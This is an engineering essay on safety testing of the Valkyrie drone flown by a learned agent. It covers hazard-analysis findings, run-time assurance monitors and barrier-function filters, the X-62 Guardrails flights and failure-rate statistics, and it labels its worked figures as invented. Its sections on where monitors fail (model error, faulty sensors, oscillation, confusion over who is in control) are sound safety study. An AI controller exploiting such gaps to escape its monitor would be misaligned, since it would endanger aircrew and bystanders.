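Bowers and Thomas's paper on the Valkyrie was on the programme of a flight-test symposium on 17 October 2023. The symposium page, Society of Flight Test Engineers' *2023* (2023), includes its abstract and lists it as the best paper of its session. MIT's headline called it "Best Paper" at the symposium, but that award went to a paper on handling-qualities testing. The abstract and the later slides give the main findings but not the team's tables or scenarios, so the worked examples below use invented figures to show how each weakness could have led to an accident.

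### Commands that were safe one at a time

The limiters compared each command with its own minimum and maximum. They did not check whether two permitted commands were dangerous together.

The aircraft in the earlier airspeed example has an automatic cut-off at a minimum speed of 130 metres per second, but in a 4 g turn, the hardest its limiters allow, it stalls below 140. If the agent commands 4 g and idle throttle at 160, each command is within bounds. But a hard turn produces a lot of drag, and with the engine idling the aircraft might lose 5 metres per second every second. After four seconds it would be down to 140, and if the agent kept pulling, the wing would stall before the speed reached the cut-off. The same turn could be safe with more throttle. The Valkyrie's flight computer may have had its own stall protection, though no published source describes any.

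Rolling and pulling together can also overload an aircraft. A fast roll puts extra load on one wing, so manufacturers often set a lower load factor limit for rolling than for a steady pull. A limiter that checks load factor and roll rate separately can allow the maximum of both at once.

The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so they could not detect an oscillation. Bowers and Thomas warn of "divergent oscillatory control inputs", like the growing swings in the earlier example of a delayed bank-angle correction. Clipping the roll rate at its maximum would eventually stop the swings growing, but the aircraft would keep rocking just as far from side to side. The automatic cut-off might not act, because speed and altitude could stay normal throughout.

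One possible remedy is to limit how fast a command can change. Suppose the agent switches between 0 g and 4 g every half second. If the flight computer lets the commanded load factor change by only 2 g per second, the swing shrinks from 4 g to 1 g. But a legitimate change from 1 g to 4 g then takes a second and a half, and the added lag can itself cause an oscillation in an agent that trained without it. The slides recommend only a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. According to the abstract, the team created new mitigations after finding the problem with combinations. Neither source describes these mitigations or says whether they also dealt with oscillations.

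### Cut-offs that nobody could move

A test team widens the cleared envelope as its confidence grows, but the speed and altitude bounds of the Valkyrie's built-in cut-off were hard to change to match. If the altitude bound was 300 metres and the team had cleared the agent only down to 1,500 metres, the aircraft could descend 1,200 metres below its cleared limit before the cut-off triggered.

Fixed bounds also made the cut-off hard to test. If the bounds are adjustable, engineers can set the minimum altitude unusually high, let the aircraft descend through it and check whether the cut-off takes control from the agent. According to the slides, the cut-off could not be tested this way on the Valkyrie without "assaulting the real limits".

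In the earlier dive example, the aircraft must stay above 500 metres and the trip is set at 970 metres. If the trip fails as the aircraft dives through that altitude at 30 degrees, and the crew needs five seconds to begin a recovery, the aircraft loses 770 metres, which takes it below the 500-metre limit.

| Altitude of the trip | Lowest point if the trip fails | Margin above 500 m |
|---|---|---|
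| 3,000 m, raised for the test | 2,230 m | 1,730 m |
| 970 m, fixed | 200 m | None, 300 m too low |

A shallower dive would reduce the danger but would not show whether the cut-off is quick enough in a steep dive. The cut-off could also be tested on the ground by feeding the flight computer a false altitude, but this would leave out the real instruments.

Bowers and Thomas recommend adjustable limits and want testers involved earlier in the design of such systems. According to the abstract, a new envelope protection mechanism "was needed". This mechanism may have been the second set of trips, in the autonomy software, since that is the only other automatic cut-off among the seven safeguards in the slides. If so, the team gained limits it could set itself, but perhaps not an independent check.

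### Who is flying the aircraft?

The remote pilot could see that autonomy mode was on, but that meant only that the agent was allowed to fly. The mode could be on before the agent had requested control, and perhaps after it had returned control or its software had crashed. Only the autonomy operator could see whether the agent was in control, so the pilot had to get this information by voice.

The table below applies the handbook's rules to one command, the remote pilot's steering of the aircraft. It is a reconstruction, with hazards taken from the Have Leash list.

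| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazards | What the pilot wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not steer after the agent has stopped and control has returned to the ground | Too close to another aircraft, leaving the airspace | Autonomy mode is on, so the agent is flying |
| Given | The pilot steers while the agent is flying | Loss of control, failed test point | The agent has stopped |
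| Too early | The pilot steers before the transition manoeuvre has levelled the aircraft | Loss of control | The agent is off, so the aircraft is ready |
| Too late | The pilot starts steering well after the transition manoeuvre has ended | Too close to another aircraft, leaving the airspace | The manoeuvre is still running |
| Stopped too soon | The pilot stops steering before the agent has taken over | Too close to another aircraft, leaving the airspace | Turning on autonomy mode put the agent in control |
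| Applied too long | The pilot keeps steering after the agent has taken over | Loss of control, failed test point | The agent's request for control failed |

How bad these would be depends on details that the Air Force has not published. If the basic autopilot takes over whenever nobody is steering, the aircraft stays level and the crew has some time to notice, though at 200 metres per second it covers 12 kilometres a minute towards the edge of the range. If the flight computer ignores the pilot's commands while the agent is flying, steering at the wrong moment has no effect. If it combines them with the agent's, or switches abruptly, the aircraft could move violently. The abstract calls the scenarios arising from this confusion "potentially catastrophic".

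Bowers and Thomas recommend showing the remote pilot the agent's status unambiguously. The remedy is simple, but it requires changes to the display and the data that feeds it. In the abstract, they report only that the team proposed mitigations.

McCafferty and Bumgardner describe the same fault in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*. The aircraft was a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. An indicator showed the operator that an experimental guidance program was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. If the program failed and handed the aircraft back, the operator might not have realised that it was time to steer. The team suggested a sound whenever the control mode changed. It also wanted the operator to expect, when switching the program on, that it would not take control,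 which is an easy way to correct the mistaken belief in the "stopped too soon" row.

In the Have Leash design, a signal showed the safety pilot directly whether the pilot or the neural network had control. Hobbs and colleagues again found that if this signal was wrong or missing, a pilot might not know that the aircraft needed flying.

### A recovery that could cause trouble

The transition manoeuvre was meant to make the change from agent to pilot safer. According to the abstract, it "introduced new unforeseen risks", but the abstract doesn't name them, and the findings in the slides don't mention the manoeuvre. However, each step of the manoeuvre's script can be the wrong action in some situations.

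If the automatic cut-off disables the agent because the aircraft is flying too slowly or too fast, the script steadies the aircraft at its current speed, which keeps it outside the speed limits.

An aircraft can sink even with its nose on the horizon. A wing has to meet the air at a small angle to produce lift, so a slow aircraft needs its nose slightly raised to fly level. If it needs 3 degrees at 130 metres per second and the script holds the nose on the horizon, the aircraft sinks at about 7 metres per second, or 400 metres a minute. This is harmless at high altitude, but it matters more if control has just been taken from the agent for flying too low and the remote pilot is slow to take over.

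Levelling the wings also stops a turn. If the agent was turning away from the range boundary or the chase aircraft when the cut-off acted, the script would send the Valkyrie straight towards it. These examples follow from the published steps and may not be the risks the team found. The software may also have included checks that the slides omit.

### Which remedies were adopted

The abstract uses different words for the different remedies, and these are the best evidence of what the team had done.

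| Weakness | Remedy recommended in the slides | Status in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Limiters passed unsafe combinations | A mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres | New mitigations "created" |
| Limiters had no memory of earlier commands | The same mechanism | Not mentioned |
| Cut-off bounds were hard to change | Adjustable limits, earlier involvement of testers | New mechanism "needed" |
| Pilot had no direct sign of agent control | An unambiguous status indication | New mitigations "proposed" |
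| Transition manoeuvre brought new risks | None published | None mentioned |

Only the mitigations for unsafe combinations are therefore known to have existed, and even these may have been rules for the crew instead of software. The abstract reports in general terms that the results led to practical improvements in the technology, the planning and the flight test. Bowers and Thomas also report that some problems needed "band-aids" because the system's design was already fixed. Test procedures could cover the remaining gaps, but Bowers and Thomas found this heavy-handed. For instance, a team without a good stall safeguard can ban hard turns below a certain speed, but then it learns nothing about how the agent behaves in such turns.

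Leveson writes in the handbook that safety work done late tends to end in redundancy or in procedures that rely on operators to catch the problem. The Valkyrie had both, in the form of a second set of trips and manual abort limits.

### Analysing a design before it exists

In Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues used the same method to find requirements before anyone built the system. The neural network would fly under a separate monitor, with a safety pilot on board, by day and in good weather.

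| | Valkyrie | Have Leash | Scale-model A320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of the project | Aircraft and agent finished | System not yet built | Design fixed |
| Who could take over | Pilot on the ground | Pilot on board | Pilot on the ground |
| What flew the aircraft | Neural network, treated as a black box | Neural network with a separate monitor | Remote pilot or conventional autopilot |
| Main result | Gaps in the safeguards, partly covered by procedures | Requirements for the design | Mostly procedures |

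The design was still open, so the researchers could change it in response to the analysis. The crew needed more feedback from the network and the monitor, and the researchers added those signals to the diagram. They also found that someone might switch on the monitor when the aircraft was already outside the permitted area or too close to the other aircraft, so they required a check before the monitor could start. Another scenario was a mismatch of units. If one program sends a speed of 500 in feet per second and the next reads it as knots, the intended speed becomes nearly 70 per cent too high.

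The researchers identified training that ignored the safety limits as a possible cause of unsafe commands from the network. Their remedy was to add penalties to the reward or include the monitor in training. They also considered the possibility that the network would send commands late, send none or fail to record its data.

Some of the researchers' requirements are less useful than others. If a status signal is wrong, for example, the requirements are that the signal shall be correct, that someone shall try to correct the error, and that the crew shall follow a contingency plan if that fails. This rewords the hazard as a requirement without solving it. The researchers describe the requirements as an early stage of work over several years and acknowledge that writing the contingency plans is a substantial task.

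In 2022, researchers at the laboratory that developed the agents had recognised that a pilot needs a direct indication of which controller is flying. The Valkyrie's remote pilot still lacked one, most likely because a separate programme had built the aircraft.

### How much weight the analysis can bear

Bowers and Thomas judged the safety framework "effective but imperfect" and STPA effective at finding new hazards. Both had a stake in these conclusions. Bowers was the lead test engineer, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and helps run a yearly workshop on the method at MIT.

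This matters little for the findings. Any engineer with access to the design could check whether a limiter remembers earlier commands or a display shows who is flying. The findings also reflect badly on the test team's own equipment, so Bowers had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The word "effective" has less support, because the slides give no count of cut-offs, near misses or unsafe commands in flight.

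The case for STPA over other methods is weaker still. The normal reviews had come first, so anything new was something they had missed. Another eleven days with the designers, operators and an outside expert in one room might have exposed the same gaps under almost any method. No second team spent the same time on a different method, so the effect of STPA can't be separated from the effect of the extra review. The gap in the pilot's display is visible as soon as someone draws a diagram of who receives which information, which the handbook acknowledges can happen with such diagrams.

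Leveson and Thomas make the much larger claim that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. McCafferty and Bumgardner, two Air Force authors who worked on the model A320 in the Netherlands, support only part of this. They examined 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. They believed STPA was likely to reveal more risks than a conventional test hazard analysis, in which a team lists what could go wrong in a test with its causes, effects and precautions, but they did not count how many of the 73 a conventional analysis would have missed. STPA also took them significantly more time, including 10 to 15 hours of study before they felt comfortable with it.

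They also write that they could not use STPA to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries, and that it was a poor way to find particular faults in hardware or software. Likewise, an analysis of who commands the Valkyrie would not reveal that AACO's simulated engine was too powerful or that a weight in the network was badly trained.

The disagreement over how long STPA takes may come partly from who does the work. In a letter in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 23-09* (2023), Sarah Summers, who teaches the method to flight testers, explains that testers need a long time because designers rarely use STPA, so the testers have to build the whole model of the system themselves. If designers gave them a model, they would only need to add the parts specific to the test. Bowers and Thomas also recommend using STPA during design, when the Valkyrie's engineers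 could still have made the cut-off limits adjustable and put the agent's status on the remote pilot's display.

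## Safety monitors that correct a command instead of cutting off the agent

After the hazard analysis, Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres, which the Valkyrie's fixed limiters could not do. AFRL engineers were already studying such mechanisms under the name run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor watches a controller in operation and overrides or corrects it to keep the aircraft safe. The least intrusive monitors change a command only as much as safety requires, and the agent keeps flying. Engineers have since flown one of these monitors on the X-62, with a human pilot giving the commands, and have simulated another correcting a neural network.

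### Latched, switching and filtering monitors

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for a recovery. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident as an example of run-time assurance with a human as the controller.

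In their Have Leash study, Hobbs and colleagues divide such monitors into three classes:

| Class | What the monitor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latched | Takes control away until some set condition is met | The Valkyrie's envelope trips |
| Switching | Flies a planned safety manoeuvre, then gives control back | The F-16's ground collision system |
| Filtering | Adjusts the command while the original controller keeps flying | The monitor flown on the X-62 in 2024 |

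The Valkyrie's safety trips belong in the latched class because they disabled the agent. The labels are somewhat imprecise, since Hobbs and colleagues describe the X-62's similar safety trips as switching. The Valkyrie's command limiters resemble a filter because they changed the agent's commands while leaving it in control, but their minimum and maximum values stayed the same whatever the aircraft was doing.

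An aircraft can carry more than one class of monitor. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) arranges them as a series of plans. Plan A is the ordinary controller, and plan B corrects it from moment to moment. Plan C hands over to a backup controller for a longer period, for example when an operator wants to pause and investigate odd behaviour, and plan D acts at once to prevent a total loss. The Valkyrie had little of the moment-to-moment correction that plan B provides.

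### Choosing the closest safe command

A filter needs each limit expressed as a safety function, h, whose value is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor.

It is not enough for h to be positive now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. The filter therefore restricts how fast h may fall:

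ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α · h(x)

Here x is the aircraft's state, u is the command, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Under this requirement, called the barrier condition, h can fall quickly far from the limit but only slowly near it, and it cannot fall at all at the limit, so an aircraft that starts inside the limit stays inside. A safety function is called a control barrier function if some command can always satisfy this condition.

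The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_agent‖², subject to ḣᵢ(x, u) ≥ −α · hᵢ(x) for every limit i

If the agent's command already satisfies every condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the aircraft receives the nearest command that does.

Suppose an aircraft is descending towards an altitude floor, and α is 0.1 per second. The barrier condition limits its descent rate to 100 metres per second at 1,000 metres above the floor, 50 at 500 metres, and 10 at 100 metres.

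The Valkyrie's agent did not command a sink rate, though. It commanded a load factor, which changes the sink rate over time, so the condition has to be applied twice. With s as the sink rate, the first application requires αh − s to stay at or above zero. Treating αh − s as a new safety function and applying the same rule to it gives a minimum upward acceleration of 2αs − α²h. In a shallow, wings-level descent, the upward acceleration is g(n − 1), so the load factor n must satisfy

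n ≥ 1 + (2αs − α²h) / g

At 500 metres above the floor and a sink rate of 50 metres per second, the filter's minimum is 1.5 g. It raises a 0.5 g command from the agent to 1.5 g and leaves a 3 g command unchanged. At 1,500 metres and the same sink rate, the minimum is just under 0.5 g, so the 0.5 g command passes. The filter is a command limiter whose minimum depends on height and sink rate. A fixed limiter with a minimum of 0 g would pass the 0.5 g command at both heights.

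The choice of α matters a good deal. Suppose the agent descends steadily at 50 metres per second and never pulls up, so that the filter has to do all the work:

| α, per second | Height above the floor when the filter first acts | Highest load factor it commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 m | 1.2 g |
| 0.5 | 200 m | 1.9 g |
| 1.0 | 100 m | 2.9 g |
| 1.5 | 67 m | 3.8 g |

A small α gives a gentle recovery but restricts the agent in a lot of the airspace. A large α lets the agent fly freely for longer but then requires a hard pull. If the aircraft can manage only 3 g at its current speed, the large α fails, even though the aircraft should stay above the floor according to the formula.

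In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their filter does not formally include limits on the commands. They therefore tuned the filter until the commands looked reasonable in simulation.

They also found a failure when they simulated an aircraft flying straight at a geofence, a vertical boundary that it must not cross. Their first safety function depended on position and velocity but not on bank angle. Rolling an aircraft doesn't change its velocity straight away, because the aircraft has to bank before it can turn, so the filter didn't use the roll command. Instead, it slowed the aircraft to a stop in mid-air in front of the boundary, which satisfied the mathematical condition but is impossible for an aeroplane.

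The team fixed this by adding a penalty for any difference between the aircraft's turn rate and a safe turn rate, which led the filter to roll the aircraft. In the next simulation, the aircraft climbed and turned left to avoid another aircraft, then turned right to stay inside two boundaries.

### Keeping a recovery available

Another method starts from a recovery that the aircraft is known to be able to fly. At every moment, the monitor's computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began immediately, and calculates

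h_I = min( smallest h along the predicted path, h_b at the end of it )

The term h_b is zero or more if the recovery ends in a condition the aircraft can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. As long as h_I is positive, the aircraft has a way out. The monitor then mixes the agent's command with the recovery command:

u = (1 − λ) · u_agent + λ · u_recovery, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I))

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is gone. The engineers choose β, which determines how early the recovery command starts to have a noticeable effect.

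Take the earlier example of an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, which loses 270 metres in a 3 g pull-up. The floor is at 500 metres, β is 0.005 per metre, and the agent is commanding 0.5 g:

| Altitude | Lowest point if recovery began now | Margin | λ | Load factor sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 m | 1,000 m | 500 m | 0.08 | 0.7 g |
| 970 m | 700 m | 200 m | 0.37 | 1.4 g |
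| 870 m | 600 m | 100 m | 0.61 | 2.0 g |
| 770 m | 500 m | 0 m | 1 | 3.0 g |

Each row assumes that the aircraft is still diving at 30 degrees. In practice the earlier corrections would already have made the dive shallower.

This λ depends on the aircraft's state, not on the agent's command, so the monitor can also weaken a good command. If the agent commanded 4 g at 770 metres, the aircraft would pull only 3 g. The closest-command filter would let the 4 g command through.

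Predicting a path also takes computing time. In docking simulations, Dunlap and colleagues compared each method's computing time with that of a simple switching monitor that used a formula for the safe region. The closest-command filter took 3.25 times as long when it used a formula and 13.3 times as long when it used predicted paths. A switching monitor that used predicted paths took 11.3 times as long, and it also "chattered", switching rapidly between the main controller and the backup. Blending is meant to avoid both the chattering and the optimisation.

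### The Guardrails flights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports the flight tests of a blending monitor called Guardrails on the X-62. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew it at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft throughout and tried to break the limits.

The pilot's stick commanded pitch rate and roll rate. Software converted the pitch rate into a load factor, and Guardrails then adjusted the load factor and roll rate, two of the three quantities that the Valkyrie's agent commanded. The recovery was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter. It turned the aircraft away from a boundary and, by holding its height constant, kept it between a floor and a ceiling.

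| Limits | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for far more than 4 g | Measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Neither limit broken, mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned parallel to it and stayed inside |
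| Geofence and floor | Approached both together, about 5 degrees nose-down | Aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pitched up, staying within both |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, with slight load factor overshoots |

In the altitude test λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot pitched down, away from the ceiling, λ quickly fell to zero. In one of the combined tests the pilot tried for about half a minute to roll towards the geofence, while the monitor banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to fly along it. The monitor gave control back when the pilot turned away, then intervened again when the pilot came back and tried again.

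The paper describes the results as a 100 per cent success, which is a little generous given the load factor overshoots. Guardrails enforced the load factor limits only by clipping the command, as the Valkyrie's limiters did. That would have been enough if the aircraft had followed its commands as smoothly as in the monitor's model, but the real response was more complicated and overshot. A slightly tighter limit on the command would probably have prevented this.

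The blending itself caused the bouncing. When the pilot pushed towards the floor, λ rose and the monitor pushed back, which restored the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command took effect again. The engineers could have reduced the bouncing by giving the monitor more authority near the limit, but they chose to leave it with the pilot. They also found the monitor began to act quite far from the floor. The aircraft broke no altitude or geofence limit, but the paper doesn't give a figure for how close it came. One of the paper's four authors, Andrew Singletary, runs a company that develops such monitors commercially, so independent tests would be useful.

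These flights did not test the monitor with a learned agent. The mathematical guarantee holds whatever the source of the commands, but the bouncing arose from the interaction between the monitor and one pilot, and a network that issues new commands many times a second could interact with it quite differently. A network trained without the monitor would also be flying an aircraft that no longer did what it commanded, which is a new difference between simulation and flight. Hobbs and colleagues planned for this in Have Leash by including separate tests of networks trained with and without the monitor. They also wanted to test the monitor with a scripted controller.

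### A neural network under a filter

Molnar and colleagues tested their filter with a trained network, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62 based on flight-test data. The network, trained with reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, commanded throttle, roll rate and load factor, the same three quantities as the Valkyrie's agent. The simulated X-62 started on course towards another aircraft. The filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision, and the simulated X-62 followed the corrected commands.

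The result is encouraging because the filter produced a workable manoeuvre using a much simpler model than the simulation's, with no information about the delays and aerodynamics of the X-62. But the network's task was to fly straight and level, which did not require it to work against the filter. A combat agent might turn back towards the other aircraft as soon as it could. The test also covered only collision avoidance, without a geofence. The team tuned the filter to keep the aircraft within its limits on quantities such as load factor and angle of attack, because exceeding them would have stopped the simulation.

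Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify a filter again when they change the main controller, which is a clear advantage for a programme that retrains its agents often. With agents that changed as quickly as DARPA's did on the X-62, evidence about the filter would stay valid longer than evidence about any one agent.

### Which of the Valkyrie's hazards a filter would remove

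| Hazard | Effect of a filtering monitor |
|---|---|
| Unsafe combinations of permitted commands | Removes it, if a safety function covers the danger |
| Growing oscillations | Stops them at the limits but may allow them inside |
| Cut-off bounds that were hard to change | Removes it, if the team can set the monitor's limits |
| Confusion over who has control | Does not remove it and may make it worse |
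| Risks in the transition manoeuvre | Makes the manoeuvre rarer but does not make it safer |

Correcting a command helps most when commands are unsafe in combination. In the earlier example, the aircraft stalled at 70 metres per second in level flight, and the agent commanded a 4 g turn with the engine idling. The highest load factor the wing can produce at speed V is (V/70)², so a filter could use (V/70)² − n as a safety function, where n is the load factor. At 160 metres per second the wing can produce 5.2 g, so the filter allows the 4 g command. Once the aircraft slows to 130 metres per second, the wing can produce only 3.4 g, and the filter would have eased the turn before then.

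However, Guardrails as flown would not have done this. Its model left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests. The paper suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. A filter prevents only the dangers that its designers have written as safety functions, so the designers would still need something like the Valkyrie's hazard analysis to identify those dangers.

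A filter could also have kept the Valkyrie away from the chase aircraft. Molnar and colleagues show how to write such a limit using the distance between two aircraft minus a safe radius, but the filter needs the other aircraft's position and velocity. The only link to the chase pilot was by voice, so the Valkyrie would have needed a data link or a sensor to get this information.

Adjustable limits also let engineers test a monitor at a safe height, as on the X-62, where the Guardrails floor was at 18,700 feet.

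Pilots can lose track of what is controlling the aircraft when they lack information, and a filter adds another controller to follow. If λ is 0.6, the aircraft is following neither the agent nor the recovery manoeuvre, so a display that shows only "agent in control" is misleading. The Have Leash design included a signal that showed the crew whether the monitor was active, intervening, off or faulty. The Valkyrie's remote pilot would have needed this signal as well as the agent's status.

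With a filter, the aircraft would also have needed the transition manoeuvre less often, because fewer test points would have ended in a cut-off. It would still have needed the manoeuvre whenever the agent's software crashed or someone switched the agent off. The Guardrails recovery turn couldn't simply have replaced the manoeuvre, because that turn is designed for an upright aircraft, and an aircraft in a dogfight may well be upside down when the agent stops flying it.

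### Errors in the model and the sensors

The guarantee applies to the monitor's model of the aircraft, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues state that it is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from that model. Guardrails modelled the X-62 as a single point with no wind and no angle of attack, which was accurate enough for altitude and position but not quite for load factor. Conventional flight software has the same weakness. Trimble (2026) reports in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that a YFQ-42 combat drone with several layers of envelope protection crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

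A monitor needs accurate sensor readings to correct commands safely. In the earlier example of a faulty airspeed reading, the aircraft was flying at 100 metres per second while its instruments showed 150. The stall filter would calculate that the wing could produce 4.6 g, when it could produce only 2 g, and would pass a 4 g command that stalled the aircraft. If the monitor itself fails, the Have Leash design automatically switches control to a safety pilot on board. The Valkyrie carried no pilot, so it would have had to rely on its trips and its transition manoeuvre.

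A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. Hobbs and colleagues leave designers to decide what rates of missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable. False alarms matter most in combat, where a monitor that limits an aircraft to 4 g or keeps it well above an altitude floor could prevent the turn that would have avoided a missile.

A monitor also does not evaluate tactics. An agent can stay above the altitude floor, inside the geofence and below 4 g while flying straight into an opponent's missile range or chasing the wrong aircraft. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

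## How much confidence the two flights can give

A monitor can limit the harm an agent does, but confidence in the agent itself requires evidence about the agent. The Valkyrie flights are relevant to four claims, and strong evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the 2023 flights supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can fly the aircraft | Flight under agent control, with measured errors in speed, altitude and load factor | Two flights and an eyewitness, no measurements |
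| The safeguards contain it | A count of dangerous situations and of how many the safeguards stopped | An official statement that they worked, no count |
| It fights well | Results against varied opponents that react to its tactics | Simulated opponents, no results |
| It can be trusted in service | Results with real sensors, real weapons and enemy countermeasures, from the version that will deploy | Nothing direct |

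### From a clean flight to a failure rate

One good flight is enough to prove that an agent trained in simulation can fly a Valkyrie, and Elder watched from his F-15 as the drone reached its assigned speeds and altitudes. Captain Tyler Brown, the lead test aircrew in August, told King that the experience "really set into stone this technology is very real", which is fair as a statement about what is possible.

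How often the agent would fail if it kept flying is a much harder question. Suppose it loses the aircraft at an average rate of λ times an hour, and the rate doesn't change. The chance of flying T hours without a loss is then

P(no loss) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

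By the rule of three, if no failures occur in n hours of flight, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour. The July sortie lasted three hours, so if the agent flew all of it without a failure, the flight rules out only rates above about one an hour. An agent that averaged one failure an hour would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flying three hours without one.

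| Hours without a loss | Loss rates excluded |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than one every 10 minutes |
| 3 | More than one an hour |
| 100 | More than one in 33 hours |
| 3,000 | More than one in 1,000 hours |
| 100,000 | More than three in 100,000 hours |
| 300,000 | More than one in 100,000 hours |

The half-hour row matters because the agent may have flown only a small part of the July sortie. The August flight would add an unknown amount of time to the total. Agents from two programmes flew the X-62 for 17 hours in December 2022. Including those hours would improve the bound to about one loss in seven hours, but it would mix different agents on different aircraft.

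For comparison, the US Air Force has lost roughly three F-16s in accidents for every 100,000 hours the type has flown. Three hours without an accident are compatible with a rate about 33,000 times as high. That rate is an upper bound, not an estimate of how dangerous the Valkyrie's agent was. The team had reasons to expect a much lower rate, but they came from simulations, ground tests and X-62 sorties, not from the three hours.

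A drone that only just meets a standard will usually fail to demonstrate that it does. If its true loss rate is one per 100,000 hours, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without a loss. At a true rate of one per million hours, the chance is 74 per cent. A single loss raises the flying time required from 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

At one three-hour sortie a day, flying 300,000 hours would take 274 years. A fleet of 1,000 drones could fly that many hours in one year, at 300 hours each, but by then the Air Force would already have bought and deployed them.

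Some failures can be held to a less strict standard. If one crash in 1,000 hours were acceptable for an attritable drone, 3,000 hours without a crash would be enough, and a determined programme could fly that many. Collisions with crewed aircraft and attacks on the wrong target still need the strict standard, however cheap the airframe.

Hobbs and colleagues cite a far larger figure, writing that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take "hundreds of billions of hours of testing". By the rule of three, 300 billion failure-free hours would show a failure rate below one in 100 billion hours. That is a hundred times stricter than one in a billion, the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners, and no combat aircraft comes anywhere near it. Their conclusion still holds at much smaller numbers, because a test programme can't fly even 300,000 hours.

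### What a cut-off counts as

Suppose that an agent flies for ten hours, that an automatic trip disables it four times, and that the aircraft lands undamaged. A press release could truthfully call this a success. The figures are invented, but they show why one label isn't enough:

| Question | Record | What the record excludes, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stay within its limits? | 4 trips in 10 hours | More than about 0.9 trips an hour |
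| Does the cut-off work when the aircraft needs it? | 4 successes in 4 attempts | A miss rate above about 53 per cent |
| Does the aircraft survive? | No losses in 10 hours | More than 0.3 losses an hour |

Each time the cut-off tripped, it worked as intended, but the agent had failed by crossing limits it received as an input. In combat, a trip would also mean a failed mission, because an aircraft that rolls level and flies straight ahead in the middle of a fight is an easy target.

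Keeping the two records apart also makes the testing problem smaller. If the agent gets into danger λ times an hour, and the safeguards miss a fraction q of those dangers, then

loss rate = λ × q

A team could aim for one loss in 100,000 hours by showing that the agent gets into danger less than once in 10 hours and that the cut-off misses fewer than one danger in 10,000. The first takes about 30 hours of flight without danger, and the second takes about 30,000 successful trials. Engineers could run those trials on the ground with the real flight computer in three weeks, at one a minute. Both bounds would then hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence, after a tiny fraction of the 300,000 flight hours needed to test the loss rate directly. This is probably the best statistical argument for surrounding an agent with simple, separate safeguards.

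But the ground trials have to resemble the dangers that arise in flight. If one danger in 1,000 begins with a false airspeed reading, as in the earlier example, the loss rate rises to about one per 10,000 hours, even though the cut-off passed all 30,000 trials, which used correct readings.

A change of surroundings can have the same effect. A boundary around the test area protects people only if the aircraft knows where it is. Search notes that when jamming removes satellite positioning, an aircraft must rely on its inertial sensors, whose position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After three hours, the aircraft could be 2.4 nautical miles from its computed position. No published account mentions jamming on the Valkyrie flights, so even a record of never crossing the boundary would apply only to flights with good positioning.

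### No reported failures

The Air Force has reported no failures on either flight. For an outsider, this is evidence that none occurred only to the extent that the Air Force would have published a failure.

The lack of bad news is decent evidence that the Valkyrie survived, but almost no evidence that the agent flew without a cut-off having to act. An observer might start by thinking it equally likely that a cut-off did or did not act at least once. If the Air Force would have mentioned it only one time in ten, its silence lowers the observer's estimate that one acted from 50 per cent to 47. News of a crash is more likely to come out, because a crash leaves wreckage and usually leads to an investigation. If the observer first put the chance of a crash at 10 per cent, and news of one would have come out nine times in ten, the same silence lowers that estimate to about 1 per cent.

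After the August flight, Bowers mentioned lessons without saying what they were. They suggest that something didn't go as planned, but they may have been about scheduling or radio calls as easily as about the network.

### Can simulated hours fill the gap?

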